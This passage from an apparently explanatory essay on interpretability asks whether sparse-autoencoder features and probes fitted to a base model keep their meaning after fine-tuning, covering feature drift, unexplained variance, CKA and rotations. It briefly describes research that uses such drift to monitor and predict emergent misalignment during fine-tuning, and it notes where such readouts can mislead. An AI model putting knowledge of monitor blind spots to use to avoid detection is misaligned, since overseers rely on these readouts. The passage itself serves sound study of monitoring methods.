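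A drift in the average doesn't show that the meaning changed either. Broadening raises the average of r from 0.5 to 0.71, but a batch of texts in which 71% mention dark clouds would do the same without any change to the weights. Du and colleagues report a case of this kind. When they put a few worked examples into the original model's prompt, its features shifted in a pattern that correlated at 0.46 with the drift from reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 40% to 75%, close to the trained model's 76%. The weights were the same before and after, so nobody would say that the examples changed what the features mean.

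Comparing the tokens that most activate a feature at each checkpoint could show whether its input role has changed. Du and colleagues give only one interpretation per feature, not one per checkpoint. Galichin and colleagues, as cited by Tsatsos, made a closer comparison. They ran autoencoders fitted to base models on the corresponding chat models and found that the features stayed relevant but became active in different patterns, which they call feature drift. On the correlation account and on input role, the content of such a feature has changed at least a little, although its direction hasn't moved.

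A dictionary can also miss a change completely, because information can move into the part of the activations that it doesn't reconstruct. The autoencoder in Fixed-SAE Track left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained at the start of training and 54% at the end. The results also depend on the choice of dictionary. Among autoencoders of different sparse designs, the directions that grew most had an average similarity of about 0.30, where unrelated directions would score about 0.05 and identical ones 1. Formatting features rose and content features fell across designs, but the exact directions differed.

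Researchers already apply readouts fitted to a base model to its fine-tuned versions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) runs each checkpoint of a model on 115 neutral prompts, encodes the activations with an autoencoder fitted only to the base model, and uses the drift to predict misaligned behaviour that emerges during fine-tuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits probes for a model's beliefs to the unmodified model, uses them to score the activations of its fine-tuned versions, and reports "probe drift" in separate tables. As long as drift correlates with the behaviour, it may not matter for prediction whether the readout's meaning has changed or the old meaning applies more or less often. The distinction does matter to anyone who interprets the new value as what the model now believes.

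*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifts a small subset of autoencoder features. To test whether the model uses these features, the paper sets the most shifted ones to zero and measures the model's maths accuracy. This can show that the features matter to the model after training, but showing that their role changed would require the same test on the original model.

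### When the axes themselves move

Fixed directions may not suit every model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, changes the basis of its vision representations as well as how active each feature is. If so, a dictionary from before the fine-tuning measures the new model along axes it no longer uses, and a drop in a feature may mean only that the same information now lies along another direction. On the correlation account, the old direction has then lost its content even though the layer still carries it.

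The paper's remedy is to penalize differences between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, which raised their CKA, the similarity score discussed earlier, to 1.0. Unlike the output penalties in the last section, which allow information to move between units, this penalty constrains the activations directly. But a CKA of 1.0 doesn't guarantee that an old readout will still work, because the score ignores rotations. If we rotated the umbrella network's middle layer by 90° so that r equalled cue B, CKA would stay at 1.0, but the old readout would be right on 600 texts instead of 900. The penalty should prevent such a rotation if it compares the activations number by number.

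Even a penalty that kept every activation exactly the same would preserve only the input role of r. The value of r would still be 1 on exactly the texts that mention dark clouds, and the old readout would still be right on 900 of them, but the head could have learned to stop using r and predict "umbrella" from cue B.
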